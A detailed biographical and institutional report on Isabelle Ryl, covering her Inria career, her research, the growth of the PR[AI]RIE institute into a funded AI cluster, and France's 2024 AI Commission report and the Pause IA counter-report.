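# Isabelle Ryl, director of the PR[AI]RIE institute and member of France's AI Commission

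## Who is Isabelle Ryl, and how did she come to lead an AI institute?

Isabelle Ryl is a French computer scientist and research manager. She co-founded PR[AI]RIE, the PaRis Artificial Intelligence Research InstitutE, and became its director in October 2018. She is also AI adviser to the president of Université PSL, the Paris university that hosts the institute. Before PR[AI]RIE, she spent more than twelve years in management posts at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology. She later sat on France's AI Commission, which gave its report to the government in March 2024. According to *Isabelle Ryl*, an undated profile on Université PSL's website, she is a professor at the Université de Lille and a knight of the Legion of Honour.

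### Inria, PSL and the 3IA institutes

The French state founded Inria in 1967 at Rocquencourt, west of Paris, under the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. Inria works in computer science, control engineering and applied mathematics, according to Hcéres, the public body that evaluates French research. Inria's basic unit is the project team. AERES's *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2014) explains that a senior scientist gathers ten to twenty-five people around a common project, and Inria's chief executive approves the team for four years. After a scientific evaluation the team continues or closes, and none may last longer than twelve years. Inria shares more than 80% of these teams with universities, engineering schools and other research bodies. It now has 220 teams, with more than 3,800 scientists, according to the page *Institut national de recherche en sciences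 et technologies du numérique* on the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

Université PSL (Paris Sciences et Lettres) is more like a federation than a single campus. Its July 2026 organisation chart, *Organigramme institutionnel* (2026), lists eleven component schools, including the École normale supérieure, Mines Paris, Dauphine and the Paris Observatory. The Collège de France and the Institut Curie are associate members. The chart also includes three national research organisations, one of which is Inria, so Ryl's move from Inria to an institute at PSL took her to a close partner.

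PR[AI]RIE is a 3IA institute (*institut interdisciplinaire d'intelligence artificielle*), a centre where university AI researchers work with specialists from other disciplines and with companies, and where students train. The idea came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament who gave the government a report on AI in March 2018. Villani argued that France trained excellent researchers and then lost many to foreign companies with better pay and more computing power. He proposed, among other remedies, a small network of public institutes that would offer AI researchers better working conditions. President Emmanuel Macron adopted the proposal that same month in a national AI strategy, and the state selected four institutes in 2019. PR[AI]RIE was one of the four, according to *Isabelle Ryl*, a teacher's profile from Mines ParisTech, one of the PSL schools.

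The institute needed a director who could bring universities, a national research body and companies into one organisation. Ryl's career had prepared her for that much more than for AI research.

### From Lille to the Paris centre of Inria

Ryl defended her doctoral thesis, *Langages de synchronisation*, at the science university in Lille on 4 December 1998. She stayed on in the city's computer science laboratory. The title page of a thesis she co-supervised there in December 2005 lists her as "Dr." and senior colleagues as "Pr.", so she probably became a professor after that.

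The fullest dated account of her later career is her speaker biography for RAISE Summit, an AI conference. According to the biography, she had spent "over 12 years" at Inria before October 2018, so she arrived in 2006 or earlier. It highlights two of her posts there: director of the Paris research centre, and deputy chief executive for transfer and industrial partnerships.

Inria's annual report for 2012, *Le numérique, enjeu social* (2013), lists Ryl as head of the Paris-Rocquencourt centre, the oldest of Inria's eight centres at the time. At the end of 2012 the centre had 39 teams and 617 people, about 15% of Inria's workforce, according to AERES, then the state evaluation agency. Inria's chief executive appoints centre directors for renewable four-year terms. A director sits on Inria's management committee, allocates budgets to the centre's teams and manages its staff.

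The centre was strongest in programming and software. About 38% of its teams worked on algorithms, programming languages and software architecture, and it was known for the programming language OCaml and Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It also worked on machine learning. The same annual report lists Sierra, a statistical learning team under Francis Bach, and Willow, a team under Jean Ponce that worked on recognising objects in images. Another team, Alpage, analysed human language by computer. Ryl was therefore managing AI researchers years before the national strategy, though they were a minority at the centre.

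AERES sent five experts to evaluate the centre she ran in September 2013. They found its leadership collegial and its decision-making clear, though they assessed the management as a whole and did not single out the director. The centre accounted for 20% of the start-ups that Inria created between 2009 and 2012 and 29% of Inria's royalties, more than its share of the staff would suggest. Industrial partners nonetheless told the experts that the centre could do more to move research into companies.

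The experts also questioned how much a director could change. Inria's head office set priorities for the support services, and the project teams guarded their independence. The director's main remaining means of influence was a fund of about €1 million a year, which had little effect on work that researchers cared about less than research, such as direct contracts with industry. The experts had seen no quantified annual objectives for the centre, except some for transfer, and concluded that this made the management's effectiveness almost impossible to measure. The centre's good figures are therefore weak evidence about Ryl's own performance as director.

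Her last post at Inria was a national one, and RAISE Summit gives her title as deputy chief executive for transfer and industrial partnerships. In French research, "transfer" means putting laboratory results to use through licences, joint laboratories with companies, and start-ups. When Inria announced her successor, it described her as acting deputy chief executive for innovation since March 2018. François Cuny, who had run a Paris-region business cluster, took over on 1 October 2018. She therefore held the post on an interim basis for about seven months, unless the longer title also covers an earlier period.

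Those seven months ran from the month of Villani's report to the month Ryl took charge of PR[AI]RIE. While universities and research bodies were preparing their bids for the new institutes, she was responsible for Inria's dealings with industry, having earlier run its Paris centre. Judging by the dates, this experience is the most plausible reason the founders chose her, though they don't prove it. She took the job before the state made its final selection of institutes in 2019.

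### Roles outside Inria and the institute

Ryl held several other posts alongside these jobs, most of them linking research and business. She sat on the board of Agoranov, a Paris start-up incubator, from 2011 to 2024. From 2014 to 2019 she was vice-president of Cap Digital, a state-backed French association of companies and laboratories for digital content and services.

She began working in public policy in June 2018, three months after the AI strategy, when she joined the Innovation Council, where ministers and outside experts set the main directions of French innovation policy. She served until January 2021. In 2024 she was a member of the expert group that carried out the interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme. The group's report, *Align, act, accelerate*, dealt with research and innovation as a way to make Europe more competitive. She was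 also a member of France's AI Commission around this time.

She has also coordinated DIM AI4IDF, a regional AI programme. A DIM (*domaine de recherche et d'innovation majeur*) is a research field that the Île-de-France region, which includes Paris, has chosen to support. Cap Digital's *Qu'est-ce que le DIM AI4IDF ?* (2022), an audio interview with Ryl, introduces her as the programme's coordinator. Its title gives her affiliation as Inria, although she had left Inria's management four years earlier. PR[AI]RIE has several parent institutions, and the interview's description attaches it to Inria, while PSL attaches it to PSL.

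### Her own research

Ryl's papers appear under two names. dblp, the main online bibliography of computer science, lists 37 papers from 1997 to 2013 under Isabelle Simplot-Ryl, some of them signed Isabelle Ryl. The earliest deal with synchronization languages, the subject of the 1998 thesis, and her co-authors on them, Mireille Clerbout and Yves Roos, both sat on the thesis jury. Clerbout also supervised Bailly's *Test & validation de composants logiciels* (2005), the Lille thesis mentioned above, whose title page names Isabelle Simplot-Ryl as co-supervisor. The name, discipline and university match those in PSL's profile of the director, so there is little doubt that all this is one person's work.

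The thesis belongs to theoretical computer science, where a "language" is a set of permitted sequences of symbols. Suppose a computer must carry out two tasks, A and B. If A must finish before B begins, only one order of events is allowed: A starts, A ends, B starts, B ends. If the tasks may run at the same time, six orders are possible, since each task must still start before it ends. A synchronization language is the full set of orders that a given rule allows. Researchers can use these sets to prove things about programs that run in parallel, which have too many cases to test them all.

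Clerbout, Roos and Ryl went on to connect these languages with rewriting systems, which are rules for turning one sequence into another. Their 2000 paper, *Semi-commutations and partial commutations*, is named after two kinds of rule. A partial commutation lets two neighbouring symbols swap places in either direction, so *xy* may become *yx* and vice versa. A semi-commutation allows the swap in only one direction. Parallel programs are a natural use for the one-way rule. If task B may start before task A ends, it can usually wait for A without harm, but if B has to wait for A, it cannot start early.

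In the 2000s her work turned practical. *An Information Flow Verifier for Small Embedded Systems* (2007), written with Dorina Ghindici and Gilles Grimaud, is one example. Small devices such as smart cards can hold programs from several companies at once, such as a bank's payment program and a shop's loyalty scheme. The bank does not want the shop to learn a customer's balance, but blocking direct access to it is not enough, because information can leak indirectly. If the payment program awards one loyalty point when the balance is above €1,000 and none when it is below, the shop can tell from the points which side of €1,000 the balance is on.

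Information-flow analysis examines a program's code for such leaks before it runs. It marks certain data as secret and traces every path by which they could affect what an outsider sees, including indirect paths like the loyalty point. A thorough analysis is difficult to run on a chip with very little memory. The usual solution is to do the hard part on an ordinary computer and attach the results to the program, so that the chip only has to check them, which is much quicker. Ryl and her colleagues kept publishing on this subject for several years, with papers on information-flow rules for smart cards that run several Java programs (2008) and on checking a program's behaviour on the device itself (2011).

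A third strand of her research concerned wireless sensor networks, in which small battery-powered instruments report their measurements by radio. She and her co-authors published work on how sensors can calculate their own positions using a moving beacon, and on how to save energy by not sending redundant readings. She also published two papers on electronic cash.

All of this work is far from machine learning, the method behind current AI, in which programs learn from examples. None of the 37 titles mentions learning or neural networks. The closest are a few data analysis papers from 2010 to 2012 on estimating sensor readings and spotting anomalies in them. Her early work is closer to the opposite tradition, in which researchers specify exactly what a program may do and prove that it complies. The dblp list stops in 2013, when she was already running a centre of some 600 people. Ryl brings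 an understanding of research to leading an AI institute, but she has not contributed to the field as a researcher.

### Her titles at PSL, and whether she still directs the institute

PSL appointed Ryl to the new post of vice-president for AI in 2024. Université PSL (2024) reports that its board approved the appointment on 14 March and that she took office the next day. RAISE Summit dates the appointment to January, but March is the safer date for the formal appointment, though the decision may well have been made earlier in the year.

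Ryl was vice-president for AI at Université PSL for eighteen months at most. The university's *Organigramme institutionnel* for August 2024 lists her in that post, under an interim president, El Mouhoub Mouhoud. By September 2025 Mouhoud was president in his own right, and PSL's *Organigramme* for that month has no vice-president for AI. It lists Ryl instead as *conseillère IA auprès du Président*, AI adviser to the university's president, as does the July 2026 chart. The change was not necessarily a demotion, because PSL reorganised most of its vice-presidencies in the same period. Sabine Cantournet, for example, who took office on the same day as Ryl with responsibility for education, now has responsibility for social matters and the ecological transition.

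She was most probably still director of the institute at the end of 2026, but this is less certain because the evidence is a set of undated web pages. PSL's profile calls her both AI adviser and director of PR[AI]RIE, so someone updated it after August 2024. RAISE Summit's biography calls her director of PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, the name of the enlarged institute since 2024. The Mines ParisTech profile is weak confirmation because, although it appears beside a course that began on 12 October 2026, it still lists her on the Innovation Council, which she left in January 2021. The July 2026 chart of the university's central management leaves out its research institutes.

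## How does PR[AI]RIE work, and what has it become under her direction?

PR[AI]RIE began in 2019 as a group of fewer than fifty research chairs. It is now a cluster of 125 scientists with €75 million in state funding and its own school.

### How it began

The plan for the institute is older than the national strategy that later funded it. Ryl and Jean Ponce, who had led the Willow team at her old Inria centre, gave its early history in slides for a visit to RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, in about 2023. They date the idea to 14 February 2017, the choice of name to 28 March and the first industrial partner to 25 October of that year. The planned institute therefore already had a name and an industrial partner when Villani proposed public AI institutes in March 2018.

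The state selected PR[AI]RIE as a 3IA institute on 24 April 2019, and the founders inaugurated it on 1 September. It opened at Paris-Dauphine, a PSL school, on 2 October, according to Université PSL's *Universities are ideally placed to train students in Artificial Intelligence*. Its five founding members were PSL, Inria, the Institut Pasteur, Université de Paris (now Université Paris Cité) and the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research.

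Inria led the institute at first and handled its finance, personnel and communications. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state signed its agreements with PR[AI]RIE and the other three 3IA institutes only in summer 2020, and that the institutes did not really start operating until 2021.

### Chairs, companies and committees

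The core of the institute is its chairs, each a funding package for one researcher, who keeps an existing post at a university or research body. The state and the academic members pay for them. Inria estimates that the four 3IA institutes financed nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in four years.

Ryl and Ponce name excellence as the main criterion for a chair, though they do not describe the selection procedure. When they made their slides, PR[AI]RIE had 46 chairs. The holders averaged 17,000 citations each, and six belonged to the French academies of sciences and engineering. Younger researchers can hold junior chairs. Chloé-Agathe Azencott of Mines ParisTech took one in 2019 to look for parts of the genome that explain observable traits, which could help doctors identify risk factors for disease.

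The 3IA institutes have brought in few researchers from abroad. Only 8% of their 150 chairs are international, and the Cour des comptes found that France's efforts to attract foreign AI researchers had fallen short of its ambitions. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in.

Companies contribute either through gifts, which jointly fund fundamental research, or through contracts for particular projects. A contract often pays for a CIFRE doctorate, in which the company employs the student and a public laboratory supervises the research. Adrien Bardes, for example, worked with Ponce and with Yann LeCun of Meta's AI laboratory on his thesis about how computers can learn from unlabelled images and video.

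In return, leading researchers work on the companies' problems, and the companies meet firms in other sectors with similar problems. The carmaker Stellantis and two suppliers, Forvia and Valeo, planned a public dataset with PR[AI]RIE that would contain simultaneous recordings of drivers and the road around them. The institute has also designed training for the bank Société Générale. Ryl and Ponce describe asking companies to donate to fundamental research as a gamble, but they think the idea caught on.

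The 3IA call required the institute to seek company funding. Philippe Pradal, a member of parliament, wrote in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a question he put to the government in spring 2023, that every 3IA institute depended on companies for a third of its budget. The sums could vary widely from year to year, depending on which company contributions the state's research funding agency, the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), accepted.

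Four bodies govern the institute: a steering committee, a management committee, a committee of chair holders and an "affiliate council", presumably for the partner companies. According to its website, in mid-2025 the institute had 48 chair holders, 79 doctoral students, 38 postdoctoral researchers, 13 industry partners and six associated partners. The associated partners have included start-ups such as Sonio, which makes AI software for prenatal ultrasound.

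### What the researchers produce

One project shows how the institute benefits from having hospitals and biologists close at hand. Immunotherapy helps the immune system attack a tumour, but only about half of eligible lung cancer patients respond to it, and doctors struggle to predict which ones will. Researchers from Mines ParisTech and the Institut Curie, a cancer centre, built a statistical model that predicts a patient's response from clinical records, scans, images of tumour slices, and data on gene mutations and gene activity (PRAIRIE, 2024). Nicolas Captier did much of the work during his doctorate, and the team published the first results in *Nature Communications*. The institute's announcement does not state the model's accuracy, so it does not show how close the model is to guiding treatment.

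Other work has little to do with medicine. Benoît Sagot and his colleagues assembled OSCAR, a collection of text in 150 languages for training language models. In 2021 it held 3 terabytes of English, 340 gigabytes of French and 900 megabytes of Basque. Tristan Cazenave and Quentin Cohen-Solal build programs that play board games, and these won 11 gold medals at the 2024 Computer Olympiad.

### From 3IA institute to IA Cluster

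The state had funded the 3IA institutes for four years, but in spring 2023 they still did not know what would happen after December. An international jury had reviewed all four a year earlier, praised their work and recommended bigger budgets. Pradal warned the government that universities and companies could not commit to recruiting without a multi-year guarantee. Sarah El Haïry, a junior minister, promised that funding for all four would continue without a break. The state then provided bridging money while it organised a new programme, IA Cluster.

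ANR opened the call on 15 June 2023. The four existing institutes could submit full proposals directly, while other universities first had to pass a preliminary selection. Sixteen experts judged the proposals, according to *IA Cluster*, ANR's account of the competition. Their co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence technology company Helsing.

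Three members of the jury reported separately on each proposal. The jury then sent the applicants eight questions and questioned them for 45 minutes after a half-hour presentation. It graded proposals from A to C in nine areas:

- the consortium
- training
- research and innovation
- European and international links
- dissemination
- ambition and strategy
- governance
- finance
- environmental impact

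During the selection process, the state cut the programme's budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. The average annual budget hardly changed, at a little over €70 million, but the Cour des comptes found that the cut had disrupted the selection and made the projects less ambitious. Applicants had to revise their plans in spring 2024, and the state accepted nine of the twelve full proposals.

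President Macron announced the winners on 21 May 2024. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI received €75 million, the largest grant, as Université PSL's *IA Cluster* reports. The Grenoble cluster and Hi! PARIS, which the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC run together, received €70 million each, and four others received €20 million. ANR names Ryl as the head of the PR[AI]RIE-PSAI project, so she can claim this success more directly than the good figures of her old Inria centre. But she led a large consortium, and ANR does not publish the jury's reasons for its choices.

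PSL now leads the project, with the same four partners as in 2019. They plan to extend its research to the humanities and the arts, and to help create 50 technology start-ups by 2030. Private co-funding stands at 33%, above the 20% minimum but below the 43% at Hi! PARIS. Université PSL's *AI training* gives the grant period as 2024 to 2029 and the number of scientists as 125.

The prime minister did not sign the funding decision until November 2024, and the official launch followed on 12 June 2025. There, the institute thanked companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, GE HealthCare and Hermès, according to PRAIRIE's *PR[AI]RIE–PSAI is officially launched!* (2025).

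Université PSL's *Training the people who will shape the future of AI* advertised 23 doctoral positions at PR[AI]RIE, supported by the new France 2030 funding and starting in September 2026. In June 2026 the institute co-organised a 24-hour hackathon on world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LeCun, who has left Meta to found AMI Labs, endorsed the event, according to ESIEE Paris' *Hackathon*.

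### The training side

PR[AI]RIE was already expanding its teaching before it won the cluster grant. In 2022 the four 3IA institutes began a joint training programme called EFELIA, short for *École française de l'intelligence artificielle*. The Paris plan, which PRAIRIE's *EFELIA-PR[AI]RIE* sets out, had large targets for its first five years:

| | At the start | Target after five years |
|---|---|---|
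| Specialist AI graduates per year | 65 | 345 |
| Students per year earning a shorter university diploma in AI | 75 | 1,270 |
| Professionals in continuing education | 80 | 620 |

The main difficulty was finding teachers. PSL proposed to train 150 of its own academics from other disciplines, 30 a year. In an earlier trial at Dauphine, lecturers were excused from a quarter of their teaching while they took an executive master's in AI, and in exchange they agreed to create an AI course in their own subject. Seven lecturers on fixed-term contracts and ten attached professors would do much of the teaching for five years, and the newly trained academics would gradually replace them.

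The cluster grant added a formal school, the Paris School of AI, which opened on 1 September 2025. Ryl directs both the school and the cluster, according to Université PSL's *First academic year at the Paris School of AI*. The school combines several existing degrees with two new ones taught in English. The International Bachelor of Science in AI starts with mathematics and computer science, then covers fields such as robotics and computer vision. The plan was to admit 30 students in its first year and reach 150 later. The Master's in AI & Society had 50 places in 2025, with a target of 80.

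### The auditors' verdict

In April 2023 the Cour des comptes concluded that the state's focus on research had kept France from falling behind, but that four years of funding was too short for the 3IA institutes, especially compared with similar German centres. In November 2025 it counted the institutes among the strategy's successes. They had given AI research a clearer structure, drawn universities into long-term planning and signed more than a hundred partnerships with companies. They had also trained more than 13,000 people a year, though this estimate comes from Inria, which coordinates the research strategy and co-founded PR[AI]RIE.

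The auditors were more critical of how the state had chosen and paid for the institutes. The 2019 jury had focused more on the proposed projects than on the strength of the universities behind them, which may be why Paris-Saclay, a major university, was not selected. Because the institutes started late, their plans risked being out of date by the time work began.

The new clusters have solved some of these problems. They have five years of funding, a common status and more private money than the state expected. But their grants mainly pay for temporary staff, and the auditors concluded that competitions for short-term money are a poor way to build lasting degree courses. PR[AI]RIE's EFELIA plan had already warned that the 3IA institutes could not train more students unless the state created new posts. The state set aside €40 million for cluster chairs on condition that universities create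 permanent positions, but it had spent none of it by mid-2025 and has moved the scheme to the next phase of the strategy.

The clusters also waited three years between the first announcement and the first commitment of funds. By 30 June 2025 the state had paid out only €61 million of the €360 million. According to the auditors, this was partly because the state wanted to assess the projects rigorously and sent them back to the applicants several times. The administrations concerned could respond to the draft findings in writing, and some responded at hearings in September 2025.

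These findings are about a national programme and are little help in judging whether PR[AI]RIE has done better or worse than the other institutes. ANR planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026. Until those results are public, the best evidence for Ryl's institute is that two international juries chose it, in 2019 and 2024.

### Work on safety and society

PR[AI]RIE has no stated specialism in AI safety, but some of its researchers work on making software reliable and fair. Adrien Taylor, for example, won a European Research Council grant in 2024 to develop methods for guaranteeing how well optimisation algorithms perform. Denis Merigoux and Karthikeyan Bhargavan created Catala, a programming language for turning laws into software. They used a proof assistant similar to Coq to show that Catala's compiler is correct, and their work exposed an error in the official program for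 French family benefits. The Catala project resembles Ryl's early research.

PR[AI]RIE also works on bias. Virginie Do received a national award in 2023 for her doctorate on responsible AI, done with PR[AI]RIE and Meta. In a project with the camera-testing company DXOMARK, researchers built a set of portrait photographs of people who had given explicit consent, and asked human judges to rate the quality of the pictures. In some scenes, most of the portraits of people with dark skin were rated near the bottom. The researchers suggested two possible causes: cameras may photograph dark skin less well, and the judges may have been less accurate with faces unlike those of the people around them.

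Thierry Poibeau (2025), one of the directors of the new master's degree, explains in *PSL Master in Artificial Intelligence & Society* that it combines machine learning with ethics, law, economics, political science and philosophy, and covers how governments should regulate AI. PR[AI]RIE was due to take part in a public event on "innovative and responsible AI" on 9 February 2026, a year after the Paris AI Action Summit, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026).

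All these projects deal with errors, bias or the social effects of AI. None is about keeping highly capable AI systems under human control, the problem Russell, the jury's co-chair, is best known for. The IA Cluster competition did little to encourage such work, since safety was not one of the nine areas in which the jury graded proposals.

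## What did the AI Commission propose, and what was her part in it?

France's AI Commission proposed that the state spend about €5 billion a year on AI for five years, and made 25 recommendations on how to spend it. Ryl was one of its fifteen members. The published report lists her name but doesn't credit any chapter or recommendation to an individual, so it doesn't show which parts she shaped.

### How the Commission worked

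The government set up the Commission on 19 September 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and gave it six months to propose how France could join the leaders in AI. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, one of PSL's schools. Ryl's fellow members included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. Members from outside the industry included the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier and Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher at Inria.

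Members sat in a personal capacity, according to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the English edition of the report, so Ryl served as an expert and did not formally represent PR[AI]RIE or PSL. Helped by fifteen rapporteurs, the members held 23 plenary sessions, on Fridays at the Collège de France, and the Commission took evidence from some 600 experts and interested parties. Its online consultation drew 6,917 responses. Most respondents did not expect AI to destroy or devalue their jobs, but many wanted training in how to use it at work. More men than women replied, and the Commission warned that the sample did not represent the French population.

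The members gave the final text their "general approval", and the recommendations represent "a majority consensus". Ryl's membership suggests that she accepted the report as a whole, but she may have been in the minority on any particular point. The chapters on research and training deal with problems she knew from her own job, but several colleagues, including Varoquaux and Bouverot, also knew them from theirs, so this is weak evidence that she wrote those chapters.

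### The plan and its price

The co-chairs gave the report to President Macron on 13 March 2024. It groups the main proposals into six lines of action:

- a national plan for public awareness and training
- a €10 billion investment fund called "France & AI"
- more computing power on French soil
- easier access to personal and cultural data
- an "AI exception" for public research
- a global system of AI governance

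The costs differ enormously. Nearly half the money would go on technology and industry, above all on computer chips, and about a third on public services. The recommendations closest to Ryl's work, and those on governance, are much cheaper. The Commission's estimates for five years include:

| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| European chips for AI | €7,700 million |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | €5,500 million |
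| AI in higher education and schools | €1,200 million |
| AI exception in public research | €1,025 million |
| Global governance of AI | €300 million |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €15 million |
| Attracting international talent | €10 million |
| All 25 recommendations | about €27,000 million |

Aghion and Bouverot defended the plan's cost before members of parliament on 26 March. The transcript is *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), from OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. Aghion said the plan would be a large increase on the roughly €3 billion of public money France had committed to AI over eight years, but would take only 0.3% of public spending. He argued that because total spending was due to rise by more than €200 billion in five years, the government could pay for AI by choosing which budgets grew fastest.

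The Commission estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to France's annual output after ten years, and Aghion argued that this growth would later help repay the public debt. The estimate assumes that French companies adopt AI widely, which the Commission thought they were slow to do. The Commission also expected automating tasks to stop raising productivity further once the whole economy had adopted AI. Only faster innovation could raise the growth rate permanently, and the Commission called that effect uncertain.

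Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament, asked whether even €25 billion could match the American technology companies. Aghion replied that public money was supposed to bring in private money. The state would provide €3 billion of the €10 billion for the France & AI fund, and private investors, mainly large companies, would provide the other €7 billion.

### The AI exception

The Commission wanted to make AI careers in public research more attractive. Companies commonly paid ten times as much as public laboratories, and the Commission accepted that the state could not match them. It thought the state could still compete on academic freedom and good students if it paid somewhat better and wasted less of researchers' time.

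The Commission estimated that public researchers spent at least a third of their time on paperwork, such as getting approval to hire someone, signing a contract with a company, answering a call for projects or setting up a course. Researchers told the Commission that they could almost always find a way to top up their salaries, but only through tedious arrangements.

The AI exception was an experiment to remove these obstacles, under the slogan "zero hindrance for researchers". Administrations would commit to answering researchers' requests within a set time, and an indicator would track how simple their procedures were. Salaries could vary with age and reputation and exceed €80,000 a year without special arrangements. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers would also earn more, and part-time work for companies would become easier. The state would at least double public funding for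 AI research, aiming to put France among the world's top five countries for AI publications.

Most of these obstacles affect public research in general. France was already simplifying its rules for all researchers, but the Commission wanted to start with AI because the general reform was too slow for such a fast-moving field. The report does not discuss how researchers in other disciplines might react to AI researchers getting higher pay and less paperwork. The timing was also awkward, because the government had just announced cuts to research and higher education budgets, which Senator David Ros complained about at the hearing.

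### Talent and training

The Commission estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 people worldwide could make a real difference to a country's AI industry, and wanted France to attract 10 to 15% of them, or 300 to 750 people. They would include researchers, engineers, product specialists and heads of fast-growing companies. Fewer than 10% of engineers in the Paris region were foreign, compared with 68% in Silicon Valley.

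To find them, the Commission proposed a small recruitment mission modelled on the one that courted London's bankers before Brexit. It would approach people and companies individually, and the state would help newcomers with visas, schools and tax. American companies had already shown how this could work by opening laboratories in Paris and hiring young French researchers, some of whom left to found start-ups there.

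The Commission proposed training many more people in AI. It distinguished specialists who build AI from people who combine AI with another field, such as law or biology, a combination it called "X + AI". It estimated that by 2034 France would need 56,000 people a year for specialist jobs and 25,000 for "X + AI" jobs. France had 16,687 specialist training places in 2021, so that number would have to more than triple.

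These figures are uncertain because they rest on only three years of data. The Commission started from an OECD study, which found that 0.35% of French online job advertisements called for AI skills and that the number of such advertisements had grown by about 45% between 2019 and 2022. It assumed that growth would continue at a similar rate for another decade. The study also predates most of the growth in generative AI, which might create such jobs faster or automate some of them.

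The shortage of AI teachers is better established. The state was already financing new courses, partly through the IA Cluster programme, but these did not cover the whole country. The Commission recommended putting courses online, bringing in professionals from companies and training academics in every discipline. Ryl's institute already had a similar plan to train PSL's lecturers.

### Risk and smarter machines

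In one chapter, the Commission considered whether people should be afraid of AI. It answered no but called for vigilance, stating that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity". It sorted the dangers by their source. Some come from faults in the systems, such as false answers and biased decisions. Others come from people who misuse the systems, for example for fraud or disinformation. The rest affect society as a whole, including job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

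The Commission was reassuring about misuse. It saw no sign that AI would permanently shift the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided the defenders adopted it too. Citing an experiment by RAND, an American research organisation, it wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. It described a threat to humanity's existence as hypothetical and said it might never materialise. It nonetheless said France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new risks early.

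In a later chapter, the Commission advised preparing for AI that is smarter than people. It expected machines to gradually overtake humans in more and more areas, on an uncertain timetable. It thought personal assistants would probably help people with every task by the end of the decade, but robots would spread more slowly because the physical world is hard to handle.

The two chapters fit together poorly. The second predicts much more capable machines, but the bad future it describes is one of weakened democracy, displaced workers and a few dominant companies. It does not discuss whether people could keep control of systems that surpass them. The earlier chapter's risk chart includes "critical emergent behavior", meaning dangerous abilities or conduct that nobody designed, but the text does not explain it.

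### Who would set the rules

The Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI and thought none had the means or the legitimacy to govern AI. It proposed a World AI Organization, which a coalition of like-minded countries would found at the AI summit that France was about to host. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also assess the state of knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.

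States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half of its seats, and representatives of research, companies, public-interest organisations and local territories would hold the other half. The Commission reasoned that a purely intergovernmental body would leave out the companies that build the technology. To keep companies from helping to write their own rules, it suggested giving responsibility for standards and audits to a separate, highly autonomous body. The Commission did not explain how a coalition's binding standards would apply to developers in countries that stayed out.

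The Commission also made two proposals for sharing the benefits of AI. An international fund would spend about €500 million a year on public-interest projects, such as free AI services and independent research. Under a "1% AI" scheme, large investors in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries.

The Commission wanted France to build up independent auditing and a shared capacity for testing AI systems. It expected demand from the European Union's AI Act, which requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale, and from companies wanting to prove their products were reliable. It approved of red teaming, in which independent testers try to make a system misbehave, but noted that experts had not agreed on what counts as a thorough test.

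The Commission opposed a single French "AI Safety Office" to enforce the Act. It argued that AI would reach every sector, so the regulator for each one, such as medicine or finance, had to learn to deal with it. Evaluation would receive €15 million over five years, about one euro in every 1,800 in the plan.

### The counter-report by Pause IA

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, responded with a counter-report backed by 14 experts and five organisations. The group accused the Commission of ignoring research on AI safety, judging risk only by what past systems could do, and confusing two open letters.

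The last charge is correct. In the chapter on fear of AI, the Commission described a declaration from spring 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that one-sentence statement in May. The Commission's footnote instead cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", a letter that another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published in March. That letter called for laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. The mistake does not undermine the Commission's argument, but it suggests that the members had not looked closely at the warning they were rejecting.

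Pause IA slightly overstated its complaint about safety research. The RAND experiment is safety research, and the chapter on evaluation covers red teaming and methods for making a model forget some of its training data. But the Commission dismissed the threat to humanity in a few sentences without engaging with the researchers who take it seriously. The charge about past capabilities is fair for the chapter on risk, where the Commission reasoned mainly from systems that existed at the time, but less fair for the whole report, since the Commission did predict that machines would overtake people.

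Pause IA also criticised the Commission's membership. It found no specialist in AI safety and counted Ryl among only four academics. It examined four other members for conflicts of interest, but not her. The Commission asked for more money for the interdisciplinary institutes and the coming AI clusters. PR[AI]RIE was already one of those institutes, and it won a cluster grant two months after the report. This does not show why Ryl supported the report.

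The co-chairs described the Commission's attitude to risk at their OPECST hearing, which took place before the counter-report appeared. Bouverot called it "reasoned optimism". Bouverot said society had noticed the dangers of social networks too late and should study those of AI sooner, and gave deepfakes, fraud and damage to the environment as examples. Bouverot proposed marking AI-generated videos, punishing fraudulent uses and teaching children from nursery school onwards to question what they see. Aghion named mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth as the main fears, and cited the Commission's study of French companies, in which those that adopted AI created more jobs than they cut. Nobody at the hearing asked whether people might lose control of AI.

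Bouverot regretted that the Commission had not covered the environment as well as it wanted. Aghion shared this regret and thought the subject probably needed its own report.

### What became of the proposals

The Commission's clearest success is in evaluation. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It links existing bodies, including Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory, without forming a new legal entity. INESIA is close to the shared testing capacity the Commission asked for, and it avoids the single enforcement authority the Commission opposed.

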